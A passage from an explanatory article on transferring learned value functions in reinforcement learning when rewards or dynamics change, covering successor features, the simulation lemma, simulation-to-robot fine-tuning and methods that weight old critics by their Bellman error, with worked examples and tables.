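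Shaping avoids this trap because it has the same effect as starting both moves in state 2 at a value of 0.81. As the values of the other moves fall, the agent eventually tries moving left. Most reward changes are also less extreme than reversing the goal. For example, values learned for standing helped Rahman and Xue's walker a little in learning to run.

### Separating what happens from what it is worth

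An old Q-value combines a prediction of what will happen with the old task's reward for it. If only the reward has changed, the prediction is still correct for the old policy. Barreto and colleagues proposed storing the two parts separately.

They describe each step by a short list of numbers φ (phi), called features, and write the reward as a weighted sum:

r = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

The weights w define the task. The agent then learns the successor features ψ (psi) of a policy, which are the discounted sums of the features it can expect to encounter:

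ψ(s,a) = E[φ(first step) + γφ(second step) + γ²φ(third step) + …]

They satisfy a Bellman equation with features in place of rewards, so an algorithm like Q-learning can learn them. Multiplying by the weights gives the Q-function:

Q(s,a) = ψ₁(s,a)w₁ + ψ₂(s,a)w₂ + …

When the reward changes, the agent needs only the new weights, which it can estimate by fitting the rewards it observes.

In the corridor, suppose the first feature is 1 when the agent enters state 5 and the second is 1 when it enters state 1. The old weights are (1, 0) and the new ones are (0, 1). For the old policy in state 3, the successor features are (0.729, 0) for moving left and (0.9, 0) for moving right. Under the new weights, both moves are worth 0. This removes the false preference for moving right but gives the agent no reason to go left, since the old policy would turn back after one step. The new calculation favors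 the correct move only in state 2, one step from the reward.

### Choosing among several old policies

The method becomes more useful with a library of old policies. The agent computes the Q-function of each one under the new weights, then takes the action with the highest value in any of them:

π(s) = the action a that maximizes the largest of Q₁(s,a), Q₂(s,a), …

Barreto and colleagues call this generalized policy improvement, or GPI. They prove that with exact Q-values, the resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the library, from every state. The agent could match the best old policy by following it to the end, and it may do better by switching partway through.

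Suppose the library contains "always left" and "always right", and a new task gives a reward of 1 for entering state 5 and 0.95 for entering state 1.

| State | Value of always left | Value of always right | GPI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.81 | Left |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.90 | Right |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1 | Right |

GPI is best everywhere, although neither old policy is. It can also produce behavior that no old policy shows. If both ends carry a penalty of 1, each old policy walks into one of them. But in every state, stepping away from the nearer end and then following one of the old policies delays the penalty longer. The GPI agent therefore keeps stepping away, so it never reaches either end and earns 0.

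If the computed Q-values have errors of up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), the same penalty as for a single policy. A second theorem compares GPI with the best possible policy for the new task. The shortfall is at most

2 / (1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance to the nearest old task + ε)

where φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector and the distance is between the weights of the two tasks. This makes precise the idea that an agent should do well if it has solved a similar task before. It is no tighter than the earlier limits, though. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.95, it allows a loss of 19, and the actual loss is zero.

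Barreto and colleagues tested the method on a sequence of 250 tasks. An agent crossed four rooms to reach a goal and could pick up three kinds of objects on the way. Every 20,000 steps, the experimenters drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for each kind. Over 30 runs, GPI with successor features earned more than twice the average return of an existing method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning. The Q-learning agent started from random weights after every change, so the comparison with Q-learning doesn't show how much better GPI is than continuing to train the old Q-function.

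In a second experiment, a simulated arm trained to reach four target positions also improved at reaching eight others. The features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the agent was learning to predict what mattered for the test tasks from the start.

### What the method requires

The features have to be chosen before anyone knows the new reward. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as one of two main limits of successor features, since a fixed set may miss something important. In the four-room experiment, an agent that learned its features from the first 20 tasks then reached good performance sooner than an agent with hand-made features that predicted the rewards exactly. The new reward doesn't have to be an exact weighted sum of the features, since *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy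 Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that aren't.

The other limit is that successor features evaluate old policies but can't directly produce the best policy for an arbitrary reward. Alver and Precup point out that matching the best of several weak policies may not help much. They looked for a small library of policies that would be good enough for every set of reward weights. With n features, n policies are enough if the dynamics are deterministic and the agent can collect each feature without the others. Each policy is trained on a task that rewards a different feature and penalizes the rest. But this result applies to undiscounted total reward, which doesn't depend on how quickly the agent collects it. To guarantee optimal discounted returns in general, the library would have to cover infinitely many tasks.

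Errors are also more dangerous when the agent takes a maximum over many estimates, because one overestimated Q-value can determine the action. Barreto and colleagues reduced this risk by continuing to train whichever old successor features had determined the agent's choice.

For someone who has only a finished DQN agent, the main obstacle is that its Q-network outputs one number per action, which combines the features with the old weights and can't be separated back into them. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) notes that GPI doesn't depend on successor features, so an engineer could evaluate the old policy under the new reward in the ordinary way, for example on recorded steps with recalculated rewards. But Barreto and colleagues question using computing time to evaluate policies that may be mediocre at the new task when it could go into training a better one.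 Successor features avoid most of that computation, but only if the engineer trained them with the old agent.

### Learning only the correction

An agent can also keep the old Q-function unchanged and learn a correction to add to it. In entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, this correction is itself the optimal value function of another task, as Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) prove in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*.

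In entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, the agent pays a price for departing from a given prior policy π₀. It maximizes the reward minus (1/β) log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)), where a larger β makes departures cheaper. The best policy still involves some randomness, and a smooth version of the maximum gives the value of a state:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(βQ(s,a))

The optimal policy π_old of the old task gives each action the probability π₀(a|s) exp(β[Q(s,a) − V(s)]). Now suppose the new Q-function is Q + K. Putting it into the formula for V gives

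(1/β) log Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(β[Q(s,a) + K(s,a)]) = V(s) + (1/β) log Σₐ π_old(a|s) exp(βK(s,a))

The state's new value splits into the old value plus a term of the same form for K, with the old optimal policy as the prior. Subtracting the old Bellman equation from the new one then leaves a Bellman equation for K alone. K is the optimal Q-function of a task whose reward is the new reward minus the old one. The ordinary maximum doesn't split this way, because the action that maximizes Q + K may maximize neither Q nor K.

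Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, with β = 1 and a prior that favors neither. The old rewards are 1 and 0, so the old policy takes the first action 73% of the time. The new rewards are 0 and 1, so the correction task has rewards of −1 and +1. Applying these rewards to the old policy lowers the probability of the first action to 27%, which matches the optimal policy for the new task.

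If the reward hasn't changed, K is zero. If no reward has changed by more than d, K can't exceed d/(1 − γ) in size, the same bound as for the ordinary Q-functions. But a correction isn't necessarily easier to learn than a new Q-function. In the reversed corridor, the correction task has a reward of −1 at the old goal and +1 at the new one, so an agent still has to find the new goal. However, the agent can learn K from the old task's recorded steps after recalculating their rewards, provided the recordings include the states that matter.

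Adamczyk and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged in this setting, and they tested it with the old V as the potential. The old goal was in one bottom corner of a maze and the new goal was in the other. Shaping reduced the number of rounds of calculation needed to solve the new task, and the reduction was larger in larger mazes. Making the wall between the corners taller, so that the two value functions were less similar, made almost no difference.

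The researchers gave the program the full rules of the maze, had it repeatedly apply the Bellman equation to every state, and measured how quickly the values stopped changing. An agent that has to explore could still lose time by following the old values into the wrong corner, and the experiment doesn't measure this.

### Faster learning with the same final result

In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, the reward stayed the same while the agent kept changing its representation of the task, and copied Q-values affected only the speed of learning. In one environment, a patient's symptoms began to improve after the agent had visited certain gene sites in the right order. In the other, a certain pattern of traffic-light changes made congestion worse. The agent wasn't given the order or the pattern, so it tracked the relevant history with an automaton,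 a small diagram of states and transitions. Its Q-table had separate entries for each automaton state.

Whenever an episode contradicted the automaton, the agent built a new one. This happened on average about twice per run in the first environment and five times in the second. The new automaton had different states, so the old Q-table no longer matched them. To fill the new table, the agent ran its recorded histories through both automata and gave each new state the Q-values of the old state that shared the most histories with it.

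| | Gene sites | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead from transfer over the first 100,000 steps | 15.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Final return with transfer | 83.6 | 64.2 |
| Final return without transfer | 83.5 | 64.0 |

These are averages over 50 runs of 500,000 steps. A stricter rule, which copied values between equivalent states whenever such states existed, worked about as well. The old values may have helped less than the early lead suggests, because the agents without transfer also restarted their exploration after every new automaton.

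The equal final returns agree with theory. Q-learning with a table converges to the optimal values from any starting values, as long as the agent keeps trying every action and its learning rate falls appropriately. In this experiment, the first update of each entry replaced the transferred value completely. Until then, the old value could influence only which actions the agent tried and what it learned about other states.

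The same argument applies to Q-values copied from a task with a different reward, even a reversed one. It doesn't apply if the agent stops exploring or keeps using the old values as targets, and there is no such general guarantee for neural networks.

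## What happens when the new task has different dynamics?

Unlike a change in reward, a change in dynamics can invalidate what an agent has learned about where its actions lead. Even a small change in dynamics can have a large effect on the values, because it affects the agent at every step.

### How a 1% difference adds up

Suppose that the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and stay the same, and that an agent follows one fixed policy in both tasks. Let p be the largest share of probability that the change moves from some next states to others. For example, if a move used to succeed every time and now fails 1% of the time, p is 0.01. Subtracting the two Bellman equations for a state s gives

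V_old(s) − V_new(s) = γ Σ [P_old(s′) − P_new(s′)] V_old(s′) + γ Σ P_new(s′) [V_old(s′) − V_new(s′)]

where P_old and P_new are the probabilities of reaching s′ from s under the policy. The first sum is the error from taking one step under the wrong dynamics. Since no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), moving a share p of the probability from the best state to the worst changes this sum by at most p/(1 − γ). The second sum passes on the error from the next state, which is at most D, the largest error in any state. Therefore

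D ≤ γp / (1 − γ) + γD, which gives D ≤ γp / (1 − γ)²

This result is the simulation lemma. It holds for every policy, so it also bounds the difference between the two tasks' optimal values. If the rewards change as well, their difference adds a third term. *Direct Knowledge Transfer for Offline Q-Learning* (2026) uses a similar decomposition to relate the gap between two tasks' optimal Q-functions to their rewards and dynamics.

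With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the lemma's bound is 99. No value can exceed 100, so the bound gives almost no information about how good the old values are. By comparison, changing every reward by 0.01 can change a value by at most 1.

Part of the problem is the proof. It counts another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so after 100 steps it has counted all of it. In fact, at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the probability is still in the same place in both tasks by then. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, keep track of this overlap and obtain

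D ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

which is about 50 in the example. They also prove that no smaller bound is possible, using a task with two states. In the old task, the agent stays in the first state and collects a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth 100. In the new one, it has a 1% chance at each step of falling into the second state, where it stays without any further reward. The first state is then worth only 50.25.

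The guarantee for reusing the old optimal policy is even weaker. Lobel and Parr show that the policy's loss in the new task is at most twice the bound, or 99.5 out of a possible 100. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from their result that a sharper analysis can't help, so progress has to come from training simulators differently.

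### Slipping moves and a locked door

The worst case happens only when a change sends the agent somewhere much worse and keeps it there. Many changes only slow the agent down. For example, if every move in the five-state corridor now fails half the time, leaving the agent where it is, moving right is still the best policy.

| State | Old optimal value | New optimal value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
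| 2 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.91 |

With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the simulation lemma bounds the error at 45, but the largest actual error is 0.23, and the order of the states by value doesn't change. An agent that knows the new dynamics and looks one step ahead with the old values estimates 0.86 for moving right from state 3 and 0.77 for moving left, so it correctly moves right. It also chooses correctly in the other three states.

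A much smaller change can do more harm. Suppose two routes lead from a junction to a goal with a reward of 1. The short route takes three moves, the last through a door, and the long route takes five. In the new task the door is locked, and an agent that tries to go through it stays in place.

| State | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Short route, one move from the junction | 0.90 | 0.59 |
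| Short route, in front of the door | 1 | 0.53 |
| Long route, one move from the junction | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The remaining states on the long route keep their old values, but the state in front of the door, which used to be among the best, is now the worst. An agent that looks one step ahead with the old values walks to the door and pushes it forever, never receiving the reward, because staying there seems worth 0.9 and turning back only 0.81. The lock causes this failure by changing the outcome of one action in one state, whereas the slipping changed the outcome of every move in the corridor without harming the agent's choices.

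It also matters whether the agent inherits V or Q. If the corridor's two controls are swapped, so that "left" moves the agent right, the optimal value of every state stays the same and the old V is still correct. But the old Q-function now assigns the higher value to the wrong control in every state. An agent can use V to find the right controls if it learns where each one leads. A Q-function may also remain useful after a milder change. For example, a Q-network trained in calm air helped Rahman and Xue's PPO agent land in wind.

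### A simulator's values on a real robot

Robotics is the main practical case. Engineers can easily collect millions of steps in a simulator, but simulators model details such as friction and contact inaccurately, so a policy that works in simulation may fail on the real robot. In *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025) assume that the simulator captures the rough motions a task requires, such as swinging a hammer towards a nail. They keep the value function from simulation, V_sim, frozen and let the real robot learn the details.

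Their method, simulation-guided fine-tuning (SGFT), makes two changes to the robot's objective. First, it uses V_sim as the potential for reward shaping. Second, it adds up the shaped rewards over only the next H steps. With the discounts included, the total comes to

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴV_sim(s_H) − V_sim(s₀)

The final term is the same whatever the robot does, so the robot maximizes the real rewards of the next H steps plus the simulator's estimate of all later rewards. With H = 1, it tries to reach a state with a higher simulated value. As H grows, real rewards matter more relative to the simulator's estimate.

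Shaping over the full horizon would leave the best policy unchanged, but cutting off the sum of rewards after H steps removes that guarantee. At the junction with the locked door, an agent with H = 3 still prefers the short route. With H = 4 it values the two routes equally, and with H = 5 it takes the long one because it can now reach the goal within H steps.

Cheng and Kolobov, who also co-wrote the SGFT paper, had earlier used old values to shorten an agent's horizon in heuristic-guided reinforcement learning. In that method, the horizon could grow during training. SGFT's robot experiments keep the horizon H fixed, so the robot relies on the simulator's values throughout training.

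### When a short horizon is enough

Yin and colleagues prove that a small H is safe if V_sim is "improvable". This is the condition that Cheng and colleagues placed on their heuristic, now applied to the real robot. In every state, some action must satisfy

E[r + γV_sim(s′)] ≥ V_sim(s)

where the average is over the real dynamics. V_sim always meets this condition in the simulator, as any policy's value function does in its own task.

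The condition also holds on the real robot if, in every state, some real action leads to the same next state as the simulated policy's action would have. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a pendulum whose real joint has friction that the simulator leaves out, so the same torque produces a different motion. The example assumes the motor has no torque limit, so it can always add just enough torque to cancel the friction and make the pendulum move exactly as it did in the simulator. V_sim is then as useful as before. As with the swapped controls, only the policy has to change.

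The theorem concerns a V_sim that is improvable and within ε of the real optimal values. A policy that solves the H-step problem exactly then falls short of the best possible return by at most

γᴴε

An earlier bound that didn't require improvability was larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γᴴ). With γ = 0.99 and H = 4, the earlier bound is about 24ε and the newer one is 0.96ε. If the robot plans with a learned model of the dynamics, the model's errors add a term that grows with H, which is another reason to keep H small.

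The proof starts from improvability, which means that the agent can always add one more step to its plan without lowering the plan's estimated return. An agent that keeps replanning therefore earns at least the return it estimated. That estimate is nearly the best possible return, since the agent could always have planned to follow the real optimal policy for H steps. The only remaining error is V_sim's error at the end of those steps, which is at most ε and is discounted by γᴴ.

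When γ is close to 1 and H is small, γᴴ is nearly 1, so the strength of the guarantee depends mostly on how small ε is. The simulation lemma doesn't ensure that ε is small, so that has to be established separately for each task.

The condition is also stricter than it needs to be. In the slipping corridor, the best action in state 3 seems worth 0.855, less than the old value function's estimate of 0.9, so the condition fails. It fails in the other three states too, because no action can cancel a slip the way extra torque cancels friction. Yet the agent chooses the best action in every state, even with H = 1. With the locked door, the condition fails only in the state in front of the door, but the agent never reaches the goal. The number of states where the condition fails is therefore a poor predictor of harm.

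Lowering the old values can make the condition hold. Subtracting 0.45 from the old values of the corridor's four states satisfies it in all of them and leaves the agent's choices unchanged. The largest error, ε, rises from 0.23 to 0.36, so for H = 1 the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.32, although the actual loss is zero. Subtracting 1 from the values around the locked door satisfies the condition there too, but the agent still gets stuck. This is consistent with the theorem, because ε is now 1 and the allowed loss of 0.9 exceeds the 0.66 that the agent could have earned from the junction.

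### Hammering, inserting and pushing

Yin and colleagues tested SGFT on five tasks with a real robot arm. Policies taken straight from the simulator did poorly on all five.

| Task | What the simulator gets wrong | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Hammering in a nail | The impact and the nail's friction | 100% within an hour |
| Inserting a table leg | Contact between the leg and the table | 70% within two hours |
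| Pushing a puck to the edge of a table | The arm's response, camera delays, and the puck's weight and friction | 100% within an hour |
| Pushing a towel | Its shape, since the simulator treats it as a puck | 100% within an hour |
| Pushing a soft ball | Its shape, for the same reason | 100% within an hour |

The method has two versions. The first uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, with H = 1. The robot starts with the policy trained in simulation and records 20 attempts. SAC then gets a new, random critic, while V_sim stays frozen. A model trained on the real dynamics generates extra steps from states the robot has visited. SAC treats each of these short sequences as a finished episode, so it doesn't bootstrap from its own critic, and all its information about later rewards comes from V_sim.

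The second version uses TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans with a learned model and normally keeps training its critic. Yin and colleagues froze the critic trained in the simulator and had the algorithm plan four steps ahead.

The experiments compared SGFT with two groups of methods. Methods in the first group are meant to produce a policy that needs no further reinforcement learning on the robot, for instance by varying the simulator's physical settings during training or by fitting those settings to a few real measurements. These policies did poorly, so adjusting the settings wasn't enough to close the gap between the simulator and the robot. Methods in the second group continue training on the robot with ordinary SAC, TD-MPC2, implicit Q-learning or RLPD. SGFT learned faster than these, reached higher success rates, and avoided the sharp drops in performance that occurred with those methods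 early in fine-tuning.

One comparison method used the same shaped rewards as SGFT with SAC, but over the full horizon. SGFT did better, so shaping with V_sim doesn't explain the whole gain. The shorter horizon may not be the only other cause, though, since Yin and colleagues credit the combination of shaping and short model-generated sequences. The comparison of TD-MPC2 with and without SGFT is cleaner because both versions plan with a learned model.

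In tests where a second simulator stood in for the real world, a walking robot did about equally well with every horizon H that the researchers tried. H made a large difference on a task where a robot had to insert a peg attached to a rope into a hole, and a longer horizon helped. The researchers had expected this because the peg task requires more precise actions, so errors in the old values do more harm. An engineer therefore can't choose H from the discount alone.

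The robots learned from measured object positions, not directly from camera images. Yin and colleagues found that every method needed time-consuming tuning on the real robot. The success with H = 1 is good evidence that V_sim ranked nearby states well on these tasks, but it doesn't establish that V_sim was improvable, since H = 1 can also succeed in the slipping corridor.

### Relearning only the dynamics

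SGFT with SAC still has to learn a new policy on the robot. *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this learning by training five separate networks in simulation. An encoder turns camera images and other sensor readings into a compact description of the state. A dynamics model predicts how that description changes after a sequence of actions, and two more networks predict rewards and values. The fifth network suggests actions.

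The robot plans its actions by generating hundreds of possible action sequences and predicting the outcome of each. It adds up each sequence's predicted rewards and the value of its last state, then favors the sequences with the highest totals. After some attempts, the program retrains the dynamics model on the observed outcomes and leaves the other networks frozen. This retraining is ordinary supervised learning and needs no bootstrapping from later values, because the robot observes the state that follows each action.

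The approach depends on the same assumption as SGFT, that the value model ranks real states correctly even if its estimates are inaccurate. Levy and colleagues checked this on two real attempts to insert a peg from the same starting position. The predicted value rose steadily in the successful attempt and stayed lower in the failed one. Two attempts are a small sample, but the robots' results provide further support.

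Levy and colleagues tested the method, SimDist, on a robot arm that inserted a peg or a table leg, and on a four-legged robot. The four-legged robot had to cross soft memory foam and, with slippery material on its feet, climb a slope covered in Teflon. It made 15 attempts on each surface, at three speeds, after about half an hour of real data.

| Method | Slippery slope | Foam |
|---|---|---|
| SimDist before real training | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
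| SimDist after real training | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Imitation policy, the starting point for the two methods below | 3 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| RLPD | 0 of 15 | Not tested because the robot became unstable |

On the slope, real training reduced the dynamics model's average prediction error from 0.076 to 0.019 on an attempt it had not been trained on. The model had predicted firm footing before training, but afterwards it predicted the slip, and the planner chose different steps.

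Implicit Q-learning also started with a value function from the simulator, but kept training it on the robot. Its failure on the slope suggests that updating an old value function with half an hour of data can be worse than keeping it fixed. But the two methods differ in many other ways, including the use of planning, so the whole gap can't be attributed to freezing the value function.

On the arm tasks, SimDist typically succeeded about twice as often as any other method. Unlike some of the others, SGFT didn't collapse, but it needed much more real data. Levy and colleagues attribute SimDist's advantage to adapting a complete model that can evaluate actions the robot hasn't tried.

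The simulated data had to be varied. The researchers included weaker policies and random disturbances so that the networks also learned from mistakes and recoveries. A value model trained only on expert data has little basis for ranking the bad outcomes that a planner evaluates. When the researchers trained on the same amount of data from the expert policy alone, success in simulated tests fell from 90% to 10% for the peg and from 85% to 5% for the table leg.

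Freezing the value model can also limit the robot's performance, because real experience never corrects the model's estimates. The arm plans one second ahead (five steps), and the four-legged robot plans half a second ahead (25 steps). Beyond that, both rely on value estimates learned in simulation. A planner with a perfect model of the locked door would still walk up to it if it looked only three steps ahead. Once the planner's model is that accurate, more data can't help. The robot would need a longer planning horizon or a value model that it can update.

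### Correcting old experience one step at a time

An agent that has kept the old task's recordings has another option. Chai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Transfer under Task Shift via Bellman Alignment*, examine how a Q-learning agent can train on recorded steps from an old task together with its own steps in the new one. The simplest way is to compute the usual Bellman target for every step and pool them all. For an old step, that target is

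r_old + γV_old(s′)

When the new task has different dynamics, the old targets contain two errors. V_old is based on continuing the old task after the current step, so it includes the old rewards and dynamics from there on. The recorded next state s′ also comes from the old dynamics, so some outcomes appear too often for the new task and others too rarely. Collecting more data from the new task doesn't correct either error in the old targets. The agent can't learn one fixed correction because the combined error changes whenever the value estimates change.

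Their remedy, re-weighted targeting, replaces the target with

r_old + γωV_new(s′), where ω = P_new(s′) / P_old(s′)

V_new is the agent's current estimate for the new task. The weight ω is the probability of reaching s′ in the new task divided by its probability in the old one, given the same state and action. Outcomes that have become more common count for more. On average over the old recordings, P_old cancels:

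Σ P_old(s′) ωV_new(s′) = Σ P_new(s′) V_new(s′)

The target now differs from the correct one only by the difference in immediate reward, which does not depend on the value estimates. Chai and colleagues call this one-step Bellman alignment.

Suppose moves failed 20% of the time in the old corridor and fail 50% of the time in the new one. A successful move has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a failed one has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If V_new is already accurate, the average targets for moving right from state 3 are as follows.

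| Target | Average |
|---|---|
| Old values, old dynamics | 0.86 |
| New values, old dynamics | 0.79 |
| New values, re-weighted | 0.74 |

Only the last one equals the true value. The agent has to correct both the values and the weights.

The agent then fits a first Q-function to the re-weighted old steps, which are usually plentiful, and uses its own steps in the new task to learn a correction. This correction only has to represent the difference in immediate reward, whereas the one that Adamczyk and colleagues add to an old Q-function also has to account for all the later consequences of the change.

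This approach keeps the old data and discards the old value function, so someone who has saved only a Q-network can't use it. It also requires that every outcome possible in the new task was possible in the old one. If the agent never slipped in the old corridor, the recordings contain no failed moves, and weighting the data can't add them. Chai and colleagues suggest leaving out the weights when the difference in dynamics is simple enough for the correction to account for.

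#### What the theory guarantees

Chai and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the agent's total shortfall from the best policy over N episodes in the new task. One part of the bound depends on how complex the difference between the tasks is, and the other shrinks as the amount of old data per new episode grows. With enough old data, the bound grows roughly as N to the power ½ + β₁, where β₁ measures the complexity of the difference. Without transfer, the exponent is ½ + β₀, where β₀ measures the complexity of the whole task. (The paper prints β₀ in both places, but β₁ follows from its theorem.) Transfer therefore helps if the difference is simpler than the task.

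The proof assumes that the old recordings cover the states and actions well, that the agent can estimate ω accurately, and that it explores by adding a bonus to uncertain Q-values. The proof applies to kernel methods, a family of statistical models that are easier to analyze than neural networks. Estimating ω may be the hardest part on a real robot, because it requires comparing the probabilities of complex next states under two sets of dynamics.

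#### What the experiments tested

Chai and colleagues used the same dynamics for the old and new tasks in their experiments. They built a four-dimensional grid with 6,561 cells, gave every state and action a random reward, and created the old task by adding more random noise to those rewards. Because the dynamics were the same, every true weight was 1, so the experiments test the replacement of V_old with V_new and the reward correction, but not the re-weighting.

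With both Q-tables and small neural networks, the aligned agent learned faster than one that used only the new task's data. Simple pooling often did worse than using no old data. The aligned agent's gain is encouraging because the noise was three times as large as the rewards and the tasks had little in common. But the noise was also independent for every state and action, so the difference between the tasks was no simpler than the task itself, and the theory can't explain the gain in that case.

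In 84 of 150 runs in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026), learning from all the available source tasks produced a materially worse policy than using only the target task's data. A method that selected what to transfer reduced this to 21 runs. Here too, lower average error in the Q-values didn't guarantee a better policy.

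## Can an agent tell whether an old estimate is misleading it?

Once an agent has taken some steps in a new task, it can compare its old value estimates with what happened on those steps. Before then, an engineer rarely knows how closely the old value function fits the new task. *One-Step Bellman Alignment Enables Provably Efficient Transfer in Online RL* (2026) describes the assumption that two tasks have similar value functions as generally untestable in practice. DQInit uses visit counts to reduce the old estimate's weight, whether or not the estimate is right. A weight based on how well the old estimate matches the agent's new data could instead fall quickly when the estimate is wrong and slowly when it is right.

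### Comparing two critics on the same steps

The agent can compute the old Q-function's Bellman error from steps it has already recorded. If the old values are correct for the agent's current policy, the error is zero on average.

In *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) use this error to decide how much to rely on an old Q-function. Their method, QAvatar, also works when the two tasks have different states and actions. For example, a robot with an extra leg has more sensor readings and joint commands than the old Q-network accepts as input. Training repeats four steps.

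1. The agent collects data in the target task and trains a new critic, Q_new, in the usual way.
2. It trains two mappings, one from target states to source states and one from target actions to source actions. Q_map(s,a) is the frozen old Q-function applied to the mapped state and action. The mappings change to reduce the squared error [r + γQ_map(s′,a′) − Q_map(s,a)]², where a′ comes from the agent's current policy.
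3. The program measures the average size of the Bellman error for both critics on the same data and sets the old one's weight to α = e_new / (e_old + e_new).
4. The actor learns to prefer actions with a high value of (1 − α)Q_new + αQ_map.

For an agent that moves at random in the corridor with the reversed goal, the old Q-function has an average error of 0.43 over the six possible moves. Mappings that swap left and right and number the states from the other end reduce this error to 0.10. The table gives α for two levels of error in the new critic.

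| Old Q-function | e_old | α if e_new = 0.2 | α if e_new = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used as it is | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Mirrored | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The mirrored Q-function is exactly optimal for the new task, but it still has an error because the check compares each value with what the current policy would do next, and that policy isn't yet optimal. The error is only certain to be small once the new policy is nearly optimal too, although Chen and colleagues suggest that an optimal Q-function from an identical task has a small error throughout training.

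### The performance bound

Chen and colleagues prove a bound for tasks with finitely many states and actions and rewards between 0 and 1. Averaged over T rounds of training, the agent's shortfall from the best possible return is at most

(log A + 1) / ((1 − γ)√T) + C × average of [α e_old + (1 − α) e_new]

where A is the number of actions. The first term shrinks as training continues, and the second depends on how accurate the two critics are. If some mapping makes the old Q-function's error zero for every policy the agent tries, α is 1 and the second term disappears.

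The bound is smallest if α is 1 when the old critic has the lower error and 0 otherwise. But the measured errors are noisy, so this rule would make α jump between 0 and 1. With the smoother formula, the expression in brackets becomes 2e_old e_new / (e_old + e_new), which is less than twice the smaller of the two errors.

The constant is

C = 2c / ((1 − γ)³ μ_min)

The constant c, which is at least 1, measures how much more often the best policy visits a state and action than another policy might. μ_min is the lowest probability with which an episode starts from any state and action. In the original corridor, with eight combinations of state and action, equal starting probabilities and γ = 0.9, C is at least 16,000. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy's return can be more than 10 below the best policy's, so the bound is informative only if the average error is below about 0.0006. The theorem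 is a reason to prefer the critic with the lower error, but it doesn't predict how well an agent will do.

### Fewer steps, more computing

In the experiments, QAvatar trains its actor with SAC and is compared with SAC trained from scratch. α starts at 0, and QAvatar recalculates it every 1,000 steps from all the stored data. The results are averages over five runs.

| Old agent | New agent | Score to reach | Steps with QAvatar | Steps with SAC |
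|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | The same with three legs | 6,000 | 126,000 | 176,000 |
| Ant (four-legged walking) | The same with five legs | 1,600 | 206,000 | 346,000 |
| Robot arm opening a door | A different arm | 90 | 48,000 | 98,000 |
| Robot arm wiping a table | A different arm | 45 | 72,000 | 98,000 |
| Car driving to a goal | Four-legged robot | 20 | 218,000 | 490,000 |

QAvatar needed between 44% and 73% of SAC's steps to reach the threshold score. Except on HalfCheetah, that threshold was close to SAC's final score, so the table mostly measures how soon QAvatar reached that level. By the end of training, QAvatar was well ahead on Ant, with 2,859 points to SAC's 1,620. On HalfCheetah it scored 11,586 to SAC's 10,986, a lead smaller than the spread between runs.

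The old agents had trained for 1 million steps on the two locomotion tasks and 500,000 on the others. If those steps count, QAvatar needed more steps than SAC on every task. It also takes about twice as long to train, because of the mappings and an extra network that keeps their outputs within the source task's range. At that rate, it would reach the threshold sooner than SAC in navigation, at about the same time in door opening, and later on the other three tasks. Chen and colleagues present the method for cases where new data costs more than computing, as it does on a physical robot.

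The researchers ran several more tests of whether α responds to the quality of the old values. In one, the old Ant agent had learned to walk forward and the new one had to walk backward. The robot is symmetric, so a good mapping exists, and α was high when the agent could learn it. When the researchers fixed the mapping so that each state and action mapped to itself, the old values were high for movement in the wrong direction, and α was low.

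In another test, the old HalfCheetah agent scored only about 1,000 points, while a good one scores about 7,000, and α fell to a small value by the end of training. Old values from the hopping robot, Hopper, didn't slow down an arm that was learning to wipe a table, although the two tasks are unrelated. These results are encouraging, but they mainly show that QAvatar can fall back on ordinary SAC when the old values are useless.

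The formula extends to several old agents by making each critic's weight inversely proportional to its error. If two old critics have errors of 0.1 and 0.2 and the new one has an error of 0.2, their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Chen and colleagues combined an Ant agent trained without front legs and another trained without back legs, and a new agent with all four legs benefited from both.

### A critic that predicts nothing can look perfect

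The comparison has a weakness at the start of training. Suppose the new critic outputs zero everywhere and the agent hasn't found any reward. Every recorded step then has r = 0, so the new critic's error is 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0, even though it has learned nothing about the task.

Suppose that, in the original corridor, the old Q-function is optimal and the agent moves at random. Seven of the eight possible moves earn no reward. The table compares the critics before and after the agent tries the eighth move, with each move recorded once.

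| Recorded moves | e_old | e_new | α |
|---|---|---|---|
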